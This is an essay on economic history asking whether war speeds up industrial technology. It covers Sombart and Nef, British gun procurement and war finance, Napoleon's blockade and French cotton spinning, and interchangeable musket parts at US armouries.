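# War as a driver of industrial and nuclear technology, and what it implies for AI

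## The claim that war speeds up technology, and how to test it

Economic historians have long debated whether war speeds up technological change. Britain became the first industrial economy during more than a century of frequent fighting, most of it against France. Two German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, near the end of the Second World War. Cases like these have persuaded many people that war drives invention, and others that invention continued in spite of war. The debate has recently extended to artificial intelligence. In *Werner Sombart and the Deep Origins of Creative Destruction*, Diebolt, Diebolt and Mishra (2026) argue that leaps in AI depend on state investment, defence spending and rivalry between countries. They see a similarity to the view of the German economist Werner Sombart, who thought that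 war had made modern capitalism possible.

Lionel Edie made the boldest version of the claim in a paper that the Hercules Powder Company circulated in 1943. He told Americans that two or three years of war were giving them as much scientific progress as they ordinarily got in 40 or 50. The American economic historian John Nef complained in *Wars and the Rise of Industrial Civilization, 1640-1740* (1944) that Edie had made no effort to prove this. It is also unclear what would count as proof, because Edie might have meant that war brings inventions forward by some decades, or that peace would never have produced them. A third possibility is that factories were only making far more of what engineers already knew how to make. That claim is much weaker, but people often offer it as evidence for the other two.

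### Sombart, Nef and McNeill

In *Krieg und Kapitalismus* (*War and Capitalism*, 1913), Sombart reversed the Marxist question of how far capitalism caused war and asked how far war had caused capitalism. He wrote of war that "here it destroys, and there it builds." Some of the building was direct, since conquest opened colonial markets. Providence's *Can the Military Boost Economic Growth* (2025), a sympathetic magazine essay, lists other ways war built capitalism, drawn from Sombart's work. Armies wanted standard goods in bulk, which taught suppliers mass production. Dealing in war bonds created the securities exchange, and drill taught men to work in large organisations.

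Sombart's most interesting argument is that war led to invention by destroying forests. He thought warships and gun foundries consumed so much timber that they stripped Europe of its woodland. In his account, the shortage pushed ironmakers from charcoal to coal and coke, and coke made nineteenth-century industry possible.

Nef denied nearly all of this, in the 1944 article and then in *War and Human Progress* (1950). *John U. Nef*, a memorial from the Society for the History of Technology, describes the book as a response to the Second World War and the atomic bomb. His evidence was that between 1540 and 1640, England was mostly at peace while much of the Continent fought, and English industry grew faster than any country's did in the following hundred years. French output hardly grew between 1540 and 1640. After 1640 England went to war much more often, and its growth slowed while France's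 picked up.

Nef then considered the two inventions he thought most important for industry, the steam engine and the smelting of iron with coke. Englishmen made both in the first decade of the eighteenth century. The steam engine was developed to drain mines, which were deep because households and peaceful trades wanted coal. Coke seems to have originated as a fuel for drying malt for beer. Serious attempts to smelt iron with mineral fuel had begun early in the reign of James I, before the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) raised the demand for weapons.

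The two men agree that wood was short but disagree about the effect. Nef thought the shortage held English industry back by a century and a half. He also pointed out that armies were desperate for metal from about 1625 to 1775, yet ironmakers hardly used coke until 1775, some 65 years after they had a working method. If military need drove this technology at all, its effect was very weak.

Nef's comparison of countries is shakier. He names Holland, and probably Sweden, alongside England as places that grew quickly before 1640, but Holland spent most of that period fighting Spain. England also had a great deal of coal, which may explain some of its growth. The contrast with Germany mainly shows that devastation is bad for industry, which Sombart never denied. Nef was more careful than his reputation suggests. He wrote that war is not a constant, and he allowed that a limited amount of mild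 war might do science more good than harm, though he thought the right amount would be very hard to achieve. A reviewer of his work in The New York Review of Books remarked that proving war never advanced economic progress is an enormously complex task.

In *Capitalism at War*, Mark Harrison raises a different problem with Sombart's thesis: war is far older than capitalism. If war gave rise to capitalism in early modern Europe but not in Assyria or Rome, something else must have been present in Europe.

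The historian William McNeill offered one possible explanation in *The Pursuit of Power* (1982), a history of arms markets and industry over about a thousand years. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Precis* (2016) summarises the book, technology sped up after about 1500 because market competition and military force interacted. Italian city-states of the fifteenth century hired their soldiers on a market and competed to improve their methods. Earthen walls that could absorb cannon balls then kept any one ruler from conquering Europe, so the rivalry continued and no one could suppress merchants or new ideas. In China, where markets had begun to develop in the eleventh century, a central government could and did undermine them. McNeill thought that the world wars of the twentieth century had brought back government command of the economy by fusing private firms with the state.

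McNeill's account survives Harrison's objection because it gives war little effect without markets. It is very hard to test, because there is no second early modern Europe to compare. Later writers have claimed more than the evidence supports. *Wars That Won the World* (Murray, 2018) credits McNeill with opening the inquiry and concludes that war drove the West to dominance. Narrower claims are easier to check, such as Priya Satia's argument that British gun contracts helped start the Industrial Revolution. *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (Ruttan, 2006) traces several American general-purpose technologies (technologies used across many industries, such as steam power and electricity) to military funding.

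### How war could help, and how it could hurt

Most of the suggested benefits start with procurement, which here means government purchases of mostly weapons and military supplies. A gunmaker with a few private customers has no reason to buy expensive machinery, but the machinery pays for itself if the government orders tens of thousands of identical muskets. Unit costs then tend to fall as the total number produced rises, a pattern called the learning curve. Ruttan thought procurement mattered more than military research budgets.

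War also changed how states raised money. In *Cliometric Approaches to War*, Eloranta and Hoffman describe how western European rulers who were short of cash for gunpowder armies bargained with their elites in representative assemblies and received taxes and cheaper loans in return. Taxes per head rose well above those of China or the Ottoman Empire. A state that can borrow cheaply can also do useful things in peacetime, though it may not.

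In wartime, governments can also bring together scientists who would otherwise work separately, assign them one problem and make them share results. A blockade can cut off imports, which makes domestic substitutes worth producing at prices nobody would pay in normal times. The producers may or may not have learned to compete by the time imports return. A government that thinks it is losing will pay for several rival designs at once and build the factory before the drawings are finished. This wastes money to save time, which private investors seldom do. Finally, fear of what an enemy may be building can make governments spend more freely even without any fighting.

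The first harm is crowding out, in which war spending draws money, labour or scientists away from civilian investment and research. Nef argued that war diverted inventors from the more numerous problems of peaceful industry. Brauer (2007) makes the same argument about computer scientists in *Is war necessary for economic growth?*, a hostile review of Ruttan. The loss is easy to overlook because an invention that nobody had time to make leaves no record. Nef worried most about theory. He thought that inventors draw on a stock of general scientific knowledge, and that war uses up the stock without replacing it. If so, a burst of wartime inventions could come partly at the expense of inventions by the next generation.

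War's destruction is more visible. Nef used an estimate that the population of the German lands fell from nearly 21 million before the Thirty Years' War to under 13.5 million around 1650. Trade suffers even where armies never arrive. Nef cites one count that privateers from Dunkirk alone took 1,614 prizes during the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–1713). Armed forces also try to stop others from copying their technology, and copying is how technology spreads. Brauer suggests that military secrecy may on balance have held computing back.

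Brauer goes further and wonders whether eighty years of military money pushed aviation towards aeroplanes when airships might have served civilians better. This is speculation, and hydrogen airships also had problems unrelated to anti-aircraft guns. But the military does buy technology to suit its own needs, which may differ from those of civilians.

### Why coincidence proves little

The French art historian Élie Faure argued that great artists and thinkers depend on war, since nearly all of them were born, died or lived for some time during a war. He noted that Isaac Newton was born in 1642, the year the English Civil War broke out. Nef thought these overlaps were due more to how often people fight than to any dependence of genius on war.

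The mistake is easier to see with made-up figures. Suppose a country spends 60 years of a century at war and war has no effect on invention. About 60 per cent of its inventions will still date from wartime. If war instead doubled the yearly rate of invention, which would be an enormous effect, the wartime share would rise only to 75 per cent. In a list of twenty great inventions, that is the difference between twelve and fifteen from wartime. Even if war had no effect, fifteen or more would fall in the war years about one time in eight.

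Real dates are harder to use than made-up ones because an invention rarely has a single date. Nef places both the steam engine and coke smelting in the first decade of the eighteenth century, which falls almost wholly within the War of the Spanish Succession. By those dates, both would count as wartime inventions, but dating by wide use would put coke smelting about seventy years later. And if war only brings forward inventions that were a few years off, more inventions will appear during the war and fewer in the years after it, with little gained over the century.

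### Tests of cause

What matters is the counterfactual, what would have happened without the war. Nobody can observe it, so the evidence has to be indirect.

The simplest check is to list what existed before the fighting began, as Brauer does for the jet engine. Frank Whittle received a British patent in 1932, Hans von Ohain was doing similar work in Germany by 1935, and a German jet aircraft flew days before the Second World War started. The war therefore produced neither the idea nor the first jet aircraft. But an industry still had to be built after that test aircraft flew, and Germany had already been rearming for years, so the early date does not show that the jet engine developed independently of war.

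A second approach compares countries that fought with countries that did not, or one that fought at home with one that fought abroad. Nef's work shows the appeal of this approach and also its problem, which is that countries differ in coal, wages, laws and much else. A natural experiment reduces this problem. Economists look for an event that exposed some places or firms to war and spared others for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a blockade that closed some ports more tightly than others. If the two groups were alike beforehand, the difference afterwards is probably the effect of the war. Even then, the result may not hold for the nation as a whole. A town that wins an arms contract may grow by hiring workers away from the next town, and comparing the two would count the neighbour's loss as part of the gain.

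Another question is what lasted once the orders stopped. A spin-off is a civilian product or industry that grows out of military work, and Ruttan's case relies on several large ones. Brauer answers that there are also "spin-ins", civilian technologies that armed forces took over, such as the shipping container. Many wartime inventions leave nothing behind. In the early seventeenth century, King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden had a light iron cannon that four soldiers could carry. Its makers' methods are said to have been lost, and European armies went without satisfactory light artillery for another century.

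For whole economies the usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labour and capital used to make it. Its growth is what remains after subtracting the growth of the inputs:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Suppose output rises by 10 per cent in a year of mobilisation, when a country turns its people, factories and money over to fighting. Capital, which earns one third of income, grows by 6 per cent, and labour, which earns two thirds, grows by 9 per cent. Together they account for 2 + 6 = 8 points of the rise in output, which leaves 2 points for better methods. Treating the whole rise as technical gain would overstate that gain fivefold. TFP is less reliable in wartime, because governments fix prices and many goods are new, but it still separates the effect of longer hours from that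 of better methods.

None of this settles what military spending should be compared with. Ruttan argues that commercial computers, jets and the internet would have come substantially later without military money. Brauer replies that the US government could have given the money for computer networks to its civilian science agency instead. Both could be right, because military spending may well speed up technology more than no spending would, but less than the same sum spent by someone else. Ruttan concedes that in most cases nobody has even calculated whether the military programmes were worth their cost to the military.

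### Fighting, fearing and buying

In this argument, "war" may mean fighting a war, fearing one, or routinely equipping an army and navy in peacetime. Ruttan asks whether it would take "a major war, or threat of war" to produce the next general-purpose technology. The threat is far less destructive, since it can create urgency and orders for equipment without ruining cities or cutting off trade.

Peacetime military buying needs to be separated from both. In the budget figures that Eloranta and Hoffman collect, defence took 88 or 89 per cent of English government spending in the war years 1710, 1760 and 1780, and 62 to 64 per cent in the peaceful years 1730, 1752, 1770 and 1790. The English state was mainly a military customer in peace as well as war, so a gunmaker's improvement in 1770 might owe a good deal to the armed forces and nothing directly to a war.

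The same figures are evidence against giving military budgets too much credit. Prussia spent 91 per cent of its state budget on defence in the 1770s, a mostly peaceful decade. That was a higher share than England reached in any of the war years listed, yet Prussia did not lead the Industrial Revolution. The comparison is rough because these are shares of state spending, not of national income. It still fits McNeill better than Sombart, since Prussia had a large army but much less of a market than England.

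## Britain's wars and the first Industrial Revolution, 1688–1815

Britain fought seven wars against France between 1689 and 1815. The historian Priya Satia argues in *Empire of Guns* (2018) that these wars did much to cause the Industrial Revolution. She counts major military operations in 87 of the 127 years between the Glorious Revolution of 1688 and the end of the Napoleonic Wars, according to *A System in Denial*, a review of her book in The New Republic. War was so frequent that its overlap with industrialization cannot show that one caused the other. Satia's evidence is what the government bought and from whom.

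### The Birmingham gun trade

In the 1690s British gunmakers could make tens of thousands of guns a year, and by 1815 they could make millions. Satia, in *Featured Faculty Research*, attributes this growth to state demand; machinery contributed little. As she explains in Smithsonian magazine's *How British Gun Manufacturers Changed the Industrial World Lock, Stock and Barrel*, each gun passed through workshops across a whole district, and each shop finished one part. Officials passed over the best gun if another was easier to make in bulk. During the long wars with France, for example, the army replaced its standard musket with the East India Company's, which was simpler to produce. When too few people could make a part, the government paid to train more. It also asked gunmakers to try new ways of organising the work.

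The biggest gunmakers were the Galtons, a Quaker family, although Quakers rejected war. In 1795 the Birmingham Quakers told them to stop making guns or leave the congregation, and Samuel Galton Junior defended himself in print. According to Stanford News' *Great Britain's need for guns, war supplies drove 18th-century industrialism*, his main argument was that every industrial job in Birmingham contributed to war in some way, so he was no worse than the copper supplier, the taxpayer or the thousands of metalworkers who made buttons and pistol springs for the army. He added that guns were also used for defence, and that nobody blames the barley farmer for drunkenness. The Quakers eventually disowned him. Satia came to think he had been right that Birmingham's industry as a whole contributed to war.

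The Lloyds and the Barclays, both related to the Galtons, owned banks with close ties to war finance, and the Lloyds also supplied iron for Galton guns. In 1804 the Galtons went into banking themselves with their gun profits, and their bank later merged into what is now HSBC. Satia's claim extends beyond guns, which she studies as one example of everything the government bought for war, including cannon, barracks, uniforms and buckles. She told Smithsonian magazine that she did not want to argue that the Industrial Revolution "was built on firearms".

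This is good evidence that war work ran all through the Midlands economy, but weaker evidence that industry needed it. Galton was defending his livelihood and had a strong reason to spread the guilt widely. And if every button maker contributed to war, we can't use a trade's contribution to judge whether it would have stayed small without war. A man who made pistol springs could have made clock springs instead. Satia also points out that British officials in India suppressed local arms-making to prevent an industrial take-off there, but this only shows that the officials believed arms-making led to industrial growth. Particular inventions are a better test of whether industry needed war.

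### Steam engines, bar iron and pulley blocks

The best-known example is James Watt's steam engine. Its cylinder needed an accurate bore because the piston slid inside it and steam escaped through any gap. Watt had tried for years with cylinders of hammered iron, which were out of round and leaked, and he turned to John Wilkinson, a cannon-borer, to bore the cylinders. Ruttan mistakenly says in his lecture that Wilkinson bored the condensers, the separate vessels in which Watt's engines cooled their steam.

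Gunfounders had worked on accurate boring for decades. Grace's Guide, an encyclopedia of British industrial history, credits Johan Maritz with a 1715 method of turning a solid cannon against the boring tool. In 1774 Wilkinson proposed casting British cannon solid too, because the Board of Ordnance, which bought the guns, rejected castings with blow holes. He patented a machine that turned the gun against a fixed tool, but later lost the patent because the idea was not new, according to Grace's Guide.

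The mill that Wilkinson built at his Bersham foundry in about 1775 was instead for boring engine cylinders, according to Science Museum Group's *Cast iron boring bar and boring head*, which describes a surviving part of it. History of Information explains that because a cylinder is open at both ends, Wilkinson could run the boring bar right through it and support the bar on both sides. A cannon is closed at one end, so the bar can enter only from the other and tends to wander.

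Military procurement had therefore paid for a trade with high standards, and Watt benefited from it. But Britain had been at peace with France since 1763, and the machine that solved his problem was a new one built for a civilian product. After that, according to Grace's Guide, demand for engine cylinders stimulated the major advances in boring. The link to military procurement also comes too late to explain the original steam engine, which Nef traced to the need to drain coal mines.

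Henry Cort's iron had a closer connection to the navy. Blast furnaces produced pig iron, which is brittle because it contains a lot of carbon. Anchors, bolts and hoops needed tougher bar iron, much of which Britain imported from Sweden and Russia. Cort, a former navy agent, ran a forge near the Portsmouth dockyard and supplied the navy with ironwork. In 1783 he patented the use of grooved rollers to shape iron, which was much faster than hammering it. In 1784 he patented puddling, in which a workman stirred molten pig iron in a furnace that kept the metal apart from the coal, until the carbon burned off. Much of his capital came from Adam Jellicoe, a navy pay official who had lent him public money. When Jellicoe died in 1789, the government seized Cort's patents, and other ironmasters used his methods without paying for them.

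Cort took out his patents just as the American war was ending, but his methods spread during the next war, with France. According to Patrick O'Brien's *The Contributions of Warfare with Revolutionary and Napoleonic France* (2011), duties on Swedish and Russian bar iron doubled after 1793, and shipping anything heavy from the Baltic became slow, risky and expensive. Imports of bar iron fell from about 50,000 tons a year in 1788–92 to about 20,000 in 1811–15, while British pig iron output grew to about 3.5 times its earlier level. The armed forces bought a good deal of iron, but much of the effect came from keeping foreign iron out, which a peacetime tariff could also have done.

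Baltic timber also became more expensive, and by 1808–11 a load cost four to five times its pre-war price, which gave people a reason to use iron and coal instead. This is a little like Sombart's argument that war created a shortage of wood, but here the price rose because of shipping problems and taxes, not because the forests had been depleted.

At Portsmouth, the navy's orders led directly to a new kind of factory. A large sailing warship needed about a thousand pulley blocks to guide its ropes, and the navy used around 100,000 a year. Marc Brunel designed a set of machines to make them, Henry Maudslay built the machines, and Samuel Bentham, the navy's inspector of works, had them installed in the dockyard. There were about 45, driven by steam, and each carried out one step, such as boring a hole or shaping the outside of the block. By 1808 they were producing some 130,000 blocks a year.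 Ten unskilled men could do what had taken 110 skilled men, so output per man rose from about 1,200 blocks a year to 13,000. (This leaves out the labour of building and repairing the machines.)

Few private manufacturers could have used such a factory, because few had a customer who wanted 100,000 similar wooden objects every year. British industry was slow to copy the system as a whole. The more important spin-off was probably Maudslay's own workshop, where many of the leading machine-tool makers of the next generation trained.

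O'Brien lists the British inventions that historians associate with these wars: the blocks, canned food, metal water tanks for ships and machinery for making biscuits. He thinks research into warship building may add to the list, but it is meagre for 23 years of fighting.

Patent records give a slightly more favourable picture. From 1794 the government added a clause to selected patents that obliged the inventor to supply the state on terms set by its own adjudicators. Billington and Lane study how officials chose these patents in *Procuring promising provisions* (2025). In *'Clause and effect'* (2023), they argue that the policy, which also attracted military inventions from outside the patent system, helped to direct technical change in Britain. But it may not have increased invention overall, because an inventor who turned to naval equipment may have set aside other work, which was Nef's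 complaint.

### Hoffman's tournament of rulers

Weapons themselves improved steadily for centuries, which was unusual before industrialisation. Philip Hoffman, one of the two authors of *Cliometric Approaches to War*, explains this in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) by modelling war as a tournament. Two rulers compete for a prize worth P, which may be territory or glory. Entering costs each of them a fixed sum b. Each then chooses an amount of military effort z, and every unit of effort has a political cost c, which is low for a ruler who can raise taxes without provoking a revolt. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort, so ruler 1 expects to gain:

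P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

If each ruler chooses the best response to the other's effort, their total effort is P/(c₁ + c₂), and ruler 1 expects a net gain of P × [c₂/(c₁ + c₂)]² − b. A ruler who would expect a loss stays out.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, entry costs 10, and both rulers have a political cost of 1. Each ruler then expects to gain 15, so they fight, and their total effort is 50. If ruler 2's political cost is 4 instead, he expects 100 × (1/5)² − 10 = −6, so he stays out. The other ruler takes the prize unopposed, and neither makes any further military effort.

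Hoffman also accounts for learning. The more effort rulers put into a weapon, the more chances somebody has to improve it, and the next war starts from the improved version. For this to continue, rulers of similar strength must fight often over valuable prizes, raise money cheaply enough to spend heavily, and be able to copy one another. They must also use gunpowder weapons, which still had much room for improvement, while mounted archery had very little. Western Europe met all these conditions. China was often ruled by a single emperor whose main enemies were mounted nomads, against whom early guns were of limited use. Eighteenth-century India had many wars, but its rulers struggled to raise revenue.

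Hoffman's main evidence comes from prices. Between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries, cannon, handguns and gunpowder in western Europe became cheaper relative to the labour, materials and capital that went into them. In a competitive market this implies rising productivity. If a gunmaker pays 20 per cent more for labour and iron but can stay in business selling muskets at the old price, he must be making about 20 per cent more muskets from the same inputs. Prices do not measure how well a gun works, so Hoffman also estimated how fast French infantry could fire. Successful shots per infantryman rose by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1600 and 1750, which would be respectable productivity growth even in a modern economy.

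The tournament model explains well why European guns improved. It explains the Industrial Revolution less well, because France was in the tournament too, and gun prices had been falling for centuries before the first cotton mills. If the tournament helped Britain industrialise, it probably did so through the taxes and ships Britain needed to compete.

### Taxes, debt and the navy

O'Brien makes this case for the wars of 1793–1815, and his argument hardly depends on inventions. Spending on the armed forces and administration rose from about 6 per cent of national income before the wars to more than 22 per cent at their end. Economic growth supplied less than a tenth of the extra tax revenue. Higher rates on things already taxed brought in 55 per cent of it, and new taxes, including the income tax of 1799, brought in 36 per cent. Ministers mostly kept the new taxes off cotton, iron, coal and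 shipping, and the burden fell more heavily on farming and food.

The money paid for a navy that prevented invasion and protected the ships carrying coal along the coast. In 1815 Britain had undisputed command of the sea and the largest merchant fleet in the world, and for decades afterwards its manufacturers could sell overseas with little fear of attack. O'Brien also thinks mobilisation took few workers that industry needed. By his estimate at most 6 per cent of the workforce served in the forces, and about 60 per cent of army recruits gave their occupation as labourer.

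O'Brien notes that none of three rival indices of industrial output shows a sharp break in either direction during the wars. In the estimates he cites, output grew by 1.8 per cent a year in the 1780s, very slightly more slowly from 1790 to 1811, by 2.8 per cent a year from 1811 to 1821, and by 3.6 per cent a year in the 1820s. The faster growth afterwards could have come from wartime investment or from Britain no longer spending a fifth of its income on fighting Napoleon, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

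Any judgement of the wars' economic effect depends heavily on the counterfactual. O'Brien compares what happened with a Britain that Napoleon's armies had invaded, and he regards a peaceful Europe as too unrealistic to deserve much attention. His comparison is reasonable for judging whether Britain was wise to fight, but less useful for judging whether war speeds up industry, since Britain would not have needed protection if nobody had been fighting. O'Rourke's *The Worldwide Economic Impact of the Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars* uses relative prices to estimate the annual welfare loss from the disruption at 1.7–1.8 per cent in Britain, 3–4 per cent in France and 5–6 per cent in the United States. On these figures, Britain gained on its rivals mainly because it lost less.

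O'Brien accepts that nobody can measure the overall balance of costs and benefits, but he is confident it was positive. In the revised version of his essay, *The contributions of warfare with revolutionary and Napoleonic France* (2017), he reaches the same conclusion and counts a more efficient state among the benefits.

### Did war loans starve industry?

Jeffrey Williamson argued the opposite in *Why Was British Growth So Slow During the Industrial Revolution?* (1984). In his view, Britain was trying to industrialise and fight expensive wars out of the same savings, so each pound lent to the government meant a pound less for machines or canals. O'Brien puts net private investment in the 1790s at £22.4 million a year and net government borrowing at £20.2 million. If borrowing displaced private investment pound for pound, private investment would have been 90 per cent higher without the loans.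 For 1801–1810, when taxes paid for more of the war, the figure is 53 per cent.

Carol Heim and Philip Mirowski replied in 1987 with evidence from interest rates. If the government had been taking nearly half of a fixed pool of savings, other borrowers should have had to pay much higher interest. Yet the average yield on consols, the government's perpetual bonds, rose only from 4.5 per cent in the 1780s to 4.7 per cent in the 1790s and 4.8 per cent in the following decade. Even in the crisis of 1797–98, the government borrowed at just over 6 per cent.

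O'Brien suggests several reasons why borrowing stayed so cheap. French armies were threatening Amsterdam, Hamburg and Frankfurt, so foreigners moved their savings to London. In 1797 the Bank of England stopped exchanging its notes for gold, which allowed banks to lend more freely. Prices then rose faster than wages, so employers had more profit to invest. Taxpayers were also paying interest to bondholders, who tended to be richer and to save more. If he is right, working people bore a good part of the cost of sustaining investment.

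Interest rates may be a poor guide to crowding out, though, because the usury laws forbade private lenders to charge more than 5 per cent. A banker who was short of funds could not raise his rate and had to turn customers away. In *Credit Rationing and Crowding Out during the Industrial Revolution* (2005), Peter Temin and Hans-Joachim Voth therefore looked at the amount of lending, and found that Hoare's, a London bank, lent less to private customers when the government was borrowing heavily. One bank with wealthy clients cannot represent the whole economy, but some crowding out almost certainly took place, as O'Brien himself allows. It is much less likely that each pound the government borrowed displaced a full pound of private investment.

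The economic historian Joel Mokyr doubted that a shortage of savings held back British growth, and he is also sceptical about the benefits of war. In *The Enlightened Economy* (2009), he explains the Industrial Revolution largely by the spread of useful knowledge among scientists and craftsmen, and O'Brien notes that he found only a few minor connections between the wars and new technology. If Mokyr is right about both savings and war, the wars mattered less than either Satia or Williamson thinks.

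### Cotton

Cotton is the hardest industry to explain as a product of war. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, credits mechanised cotton spinning with a quarter of total factor productivity growth in British industry between 1780 and 1860. But armies wore wool, and the drapers whom Satia lists among the first major war contractors were woollen drapers. Napoleon's army used no cotton cloth. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame, which began to mechanise cotton production, date from the years of peace after 1763.

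The New Republic mentions two personal links between cotton and weapons or metalwork. John Wyatt, who invented an early roller-spinning machine, had previously developed machinery for boring metal, though this links cotton to metalworking more than to war. Eli Whitney, the American inventor of the cotton gin, made muskets for his government, but he got his first musket contract in 1798, four years after he patented the gin.

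The navy probably did more for cotton than the army's contractors did. Britain exported somewhere between 56 and 76 per cent of its cotton output, and all its raw cotton came by sea. The industry gained a lot from safe shipping and from the low taxes that O'Brien describes. But 86 per cent of the exported yarn went to Europe, where the wars repeatedly closed the ports.

### French spinning under Napoleon's blockade

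The economist Réka Juhász used those closed ports as a natural experiment in a 2018 paper, the best statistical study of war and industry in this period. At the start of the Napoleonic Wars, French spinners could not compete with British yarn. Napoleon then tried to keep all British goods off the Continent. He never succeeded, but he made smuggling expensive, and far more so in some places than in others. French troops controlled much of the northern coast, but Britain dominated the Mediterranean, and after the Spanish rose against French rule in 1808, British goods could enter France over the Pyrenees. Yarn that had once crossed the Channel now had to take a long route to northern France, while the south was almost as exposed to British competition as before.

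Juhász used shipping reports from Lloyd's List to work out the cheapest route from London to each French department (an administrative district) before and during the blockade. She counted a kilometre by sea as 0.15 of a kilometre by land, because sea transport was so much cheaper. On this measure the average distance to London rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. She then compared 88 departments in 1803 and 1812 with the equation:

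S = a + d + γ × ln D

S is the number of mechanised spindles per thousand inhabitants, and D is the distance to London. The term a captures anything permanent about a department, such as its rivers, and d captures any change between the two years that was the same for every department. γ is then the effect on S of a department becoming harder for British yarn to reach.

In the 2015 draft, Juhász estimates γ at 33.11, so doubling the distance to London added about 23 spindles per thousand people. A department at the 75th percentile of the increase in distance gained more spinning capacity than one at the 25th, and the difference was about equal to the average department's capacity in 1812. Across the French Empire, capacity rose from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million. It grew most in the departments along the English Channel and declined in those on the Spanish border, where the modern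 firms went bankrupt.

The gains lasted for decades. Each extra spindle a department had in 1812 because of the blockade was associated with about three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. The published article, *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018), also finds that the better protected departments had higher industrial output per head up to the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

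This effect came from differences in how well each department was shielded from British competition, not from the fighting itself. The whole French Empire was at war, so anything that war did equally everywhere cannot explain the differences between departments. A tariff that varied in the same way as the shielding should have had much the same result. Military orders do not explain the pattern either. Woollen spinning, which did supply the army, showed no similar shift towards the protected areas, and neither did leather tanning. Differences in conscription did not account for the result. Nor was Napoleon trying to help the cotton industry. He disliked its dependence on imports, taxed raw cotton heavily and offered a million francs to anyone who could invent a machine for spinning flax.

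The study also concerns the adoption of machines that already existed in Britain, and because it compares places within the French Empire, it cannot measure how much France gained overall. In *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, an economic historian who blogs as Pseudoerasmus (2016) admires the method but points out that protection continued well after 1815, with France banning British cotton cloth until 1860. In the late 1850s French output per worker in cotton spinning was still about 40 per cent of the British level, and French yarn and cloth cost about 25 per cent more. Juhász replied that France was indeed uncompetitive in cloth, but that it was hard to see how it would otherwise have moved into factory production so early.

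In a 2017 interview with the American Economic Association, she also said that arguments for protecting young industries only really work for countries behind the technological frontier. British spinners were already at the frontier, and the blockade made the journey to their best customers longer and more expensive.

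## Government armouries and interchangeable parts

The Birmingham gunmakers divided the work on a musket among many shops, but somebody still had to file the metal parts until they fitted one another. The most difficult piece was the lock, the mechanism that fired the gun. *Conservative Innovators and Military Small Arms* (Malone, Raber and colleagues, 1989) describes how the US government's armoury at Springfield, Massachusetts, made locks in 1810. Workers filed the parts of each lock together until it moved smoothly, stamped them with identifying numbers, and only then hardened the metal. A part from another lock would probably not fit, so a soldier whose lock broke needed a gunsmith as well as a spare part.

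Parts are interchangeable if any one of them will work in any gun of the same model. To make them, an armoury needed a model gun for everyone to copy. It also needed gauges, because in 1815 factories had no practical way to specify and measure dimensions exactly. A typical gauge was a metal plate with a slot or a part-shaped hollow, and the workman filed his part until it fitted. The best gauges set two limits. To check the bore of a barrel, an inspector used one plug that had to go in and a slightly thicker one that had not to. In one surviving American set from the 1840s, the plugs differ by 0.009 inch, which is the tolerance, or the amount of error allowed. Specialised machines could bring a part close to its final shape. Inspectors also had to be willing to reject whatever failed the gauge.

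### Gribeauval and Blanc

The idea of interchangeable parts came to America from French artillery officers. Jean-Baptiste de Gribeauval, who became the artillery's first inspector-general in 1775, suspected that inspectors were too friendly with the suppliers they checked. *Engineering the Revolution*, a London Review of Books review of Ken Alder's history of French arms-making, describes how he reduced their discretion. Inspectors already used a gauge to catch cannonballs that were too large, but they judged by eye whether a ball was too small. Gribeauval added a second, smaller gauge that the ball must not pass through, and he had all the gauges made at one arsenal in Strasbourg.

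He also supported Honoré Blanc, a gunsmith who wanted to make musket locks the same way. Blanc worked in the dungeon of the Château de Vincennes, partly for his own safety, because the plan threatened other gunsmiths' livelihoods. Thomas Jefferson, then the American ambassador, visited him in 1785 and wrote home that he had assembled several locks himself from the mixed parts of fifty, and that the parts fitted perfectly. Blanc thought he could sell muskets for two livres less than the usual price.

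At the start of the nineteenth century, Blanc's factory at Roanne was making 10,000 locks and 2,000 muskets a year, but without the expected savings. Its costs were high, and its workers still did a lot of filing by hand. Napoleon's government closed it in 1807.

### Whitney and the War of 1812

According to Ruttan, the US Congress set up public armouries in 1794 because private contractors had performed badly and some were corrupt. The main two were Springfield and Harpers Ferry, in Virginia. The army also kept buying from contractors, the most famous of whom was Eli Whitney.

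Malone and colleagues could find no primary source for the legend that Whitney proved he had invented interchangeable parts by assembling ten locks from a pile of mixed parts in front of the Secretary of War. Locks from his factory that researchers later tested did not interchange. Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War* reports that Whitney was close to bankruptcy and that the government wanted to look prepared for a possible war with France. He promised 10,000 muskets in two years but took eight, and most of the work in his factory was hand filing. American Heritage's *Eli Whitney's Other Talent* traces the correction to a 1960 article by the historian Robert Woodbury, though schools went on teaching the legend.

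Whitney even opposed the first official attempt at interchangeable muskets. During the War of 1812 Callender Irvine, who bought the army's supplies, tried to impose a new model on every contractor. Whitney sneered at the cost of such exactness and insisted on the terms of his existing contract. The head of the Springfield armoury called it a "ridiculous idea" to make lock parts that would fit any lock, because the tools would wear out of shape. The armouries made only a few of Irvine's muskets before the army dropped the model. Springfield spent more of the war repairing defective old muskets than making serviceable new ones.

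The war discredited the old way of buying guns. In 1815, within months of the peace, the army's Ordnance Department took control of both armouries. Its officers made uniformity their policy and kept to it for nearly 35 years.

### Springfield and Harpers Ferry

Springfield's superintendent, Roswell Lee, began with the barrels, which often burst. Water-powered hammers replaced hand welding and saved 27.5 cents a barrel. He then hired Thomas Blanchard, a Massachusetts mechanic who had invented a lathe for the musket's wooden stock. The stock has irregular curves that an ordinary lathe cannot cut. Blanchard's machine slowly turned a finished model and a rough piece of walnut side by side. A wheel rolled along the model, moving in and out with its shape, and a fast-spinning cutter made the same movements against the walnut.

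By the mid-1820s Blanchard had 14 machines at Springfield, each doing one step, much like the block machines at Portsmouth. They did about half the work on a gunstock. The piece rate for the whole job fell from more than a dollar to 82 cents, but was back up to 90 cents by 1837. The larger saving came when Cyrus Buckland, the armoury's chief machinist, redesigned the machines in the 1840s. By 1854 a stock cost 42 cents in wages and took just under an hour and a half, though two thirds of that time was still hand work.

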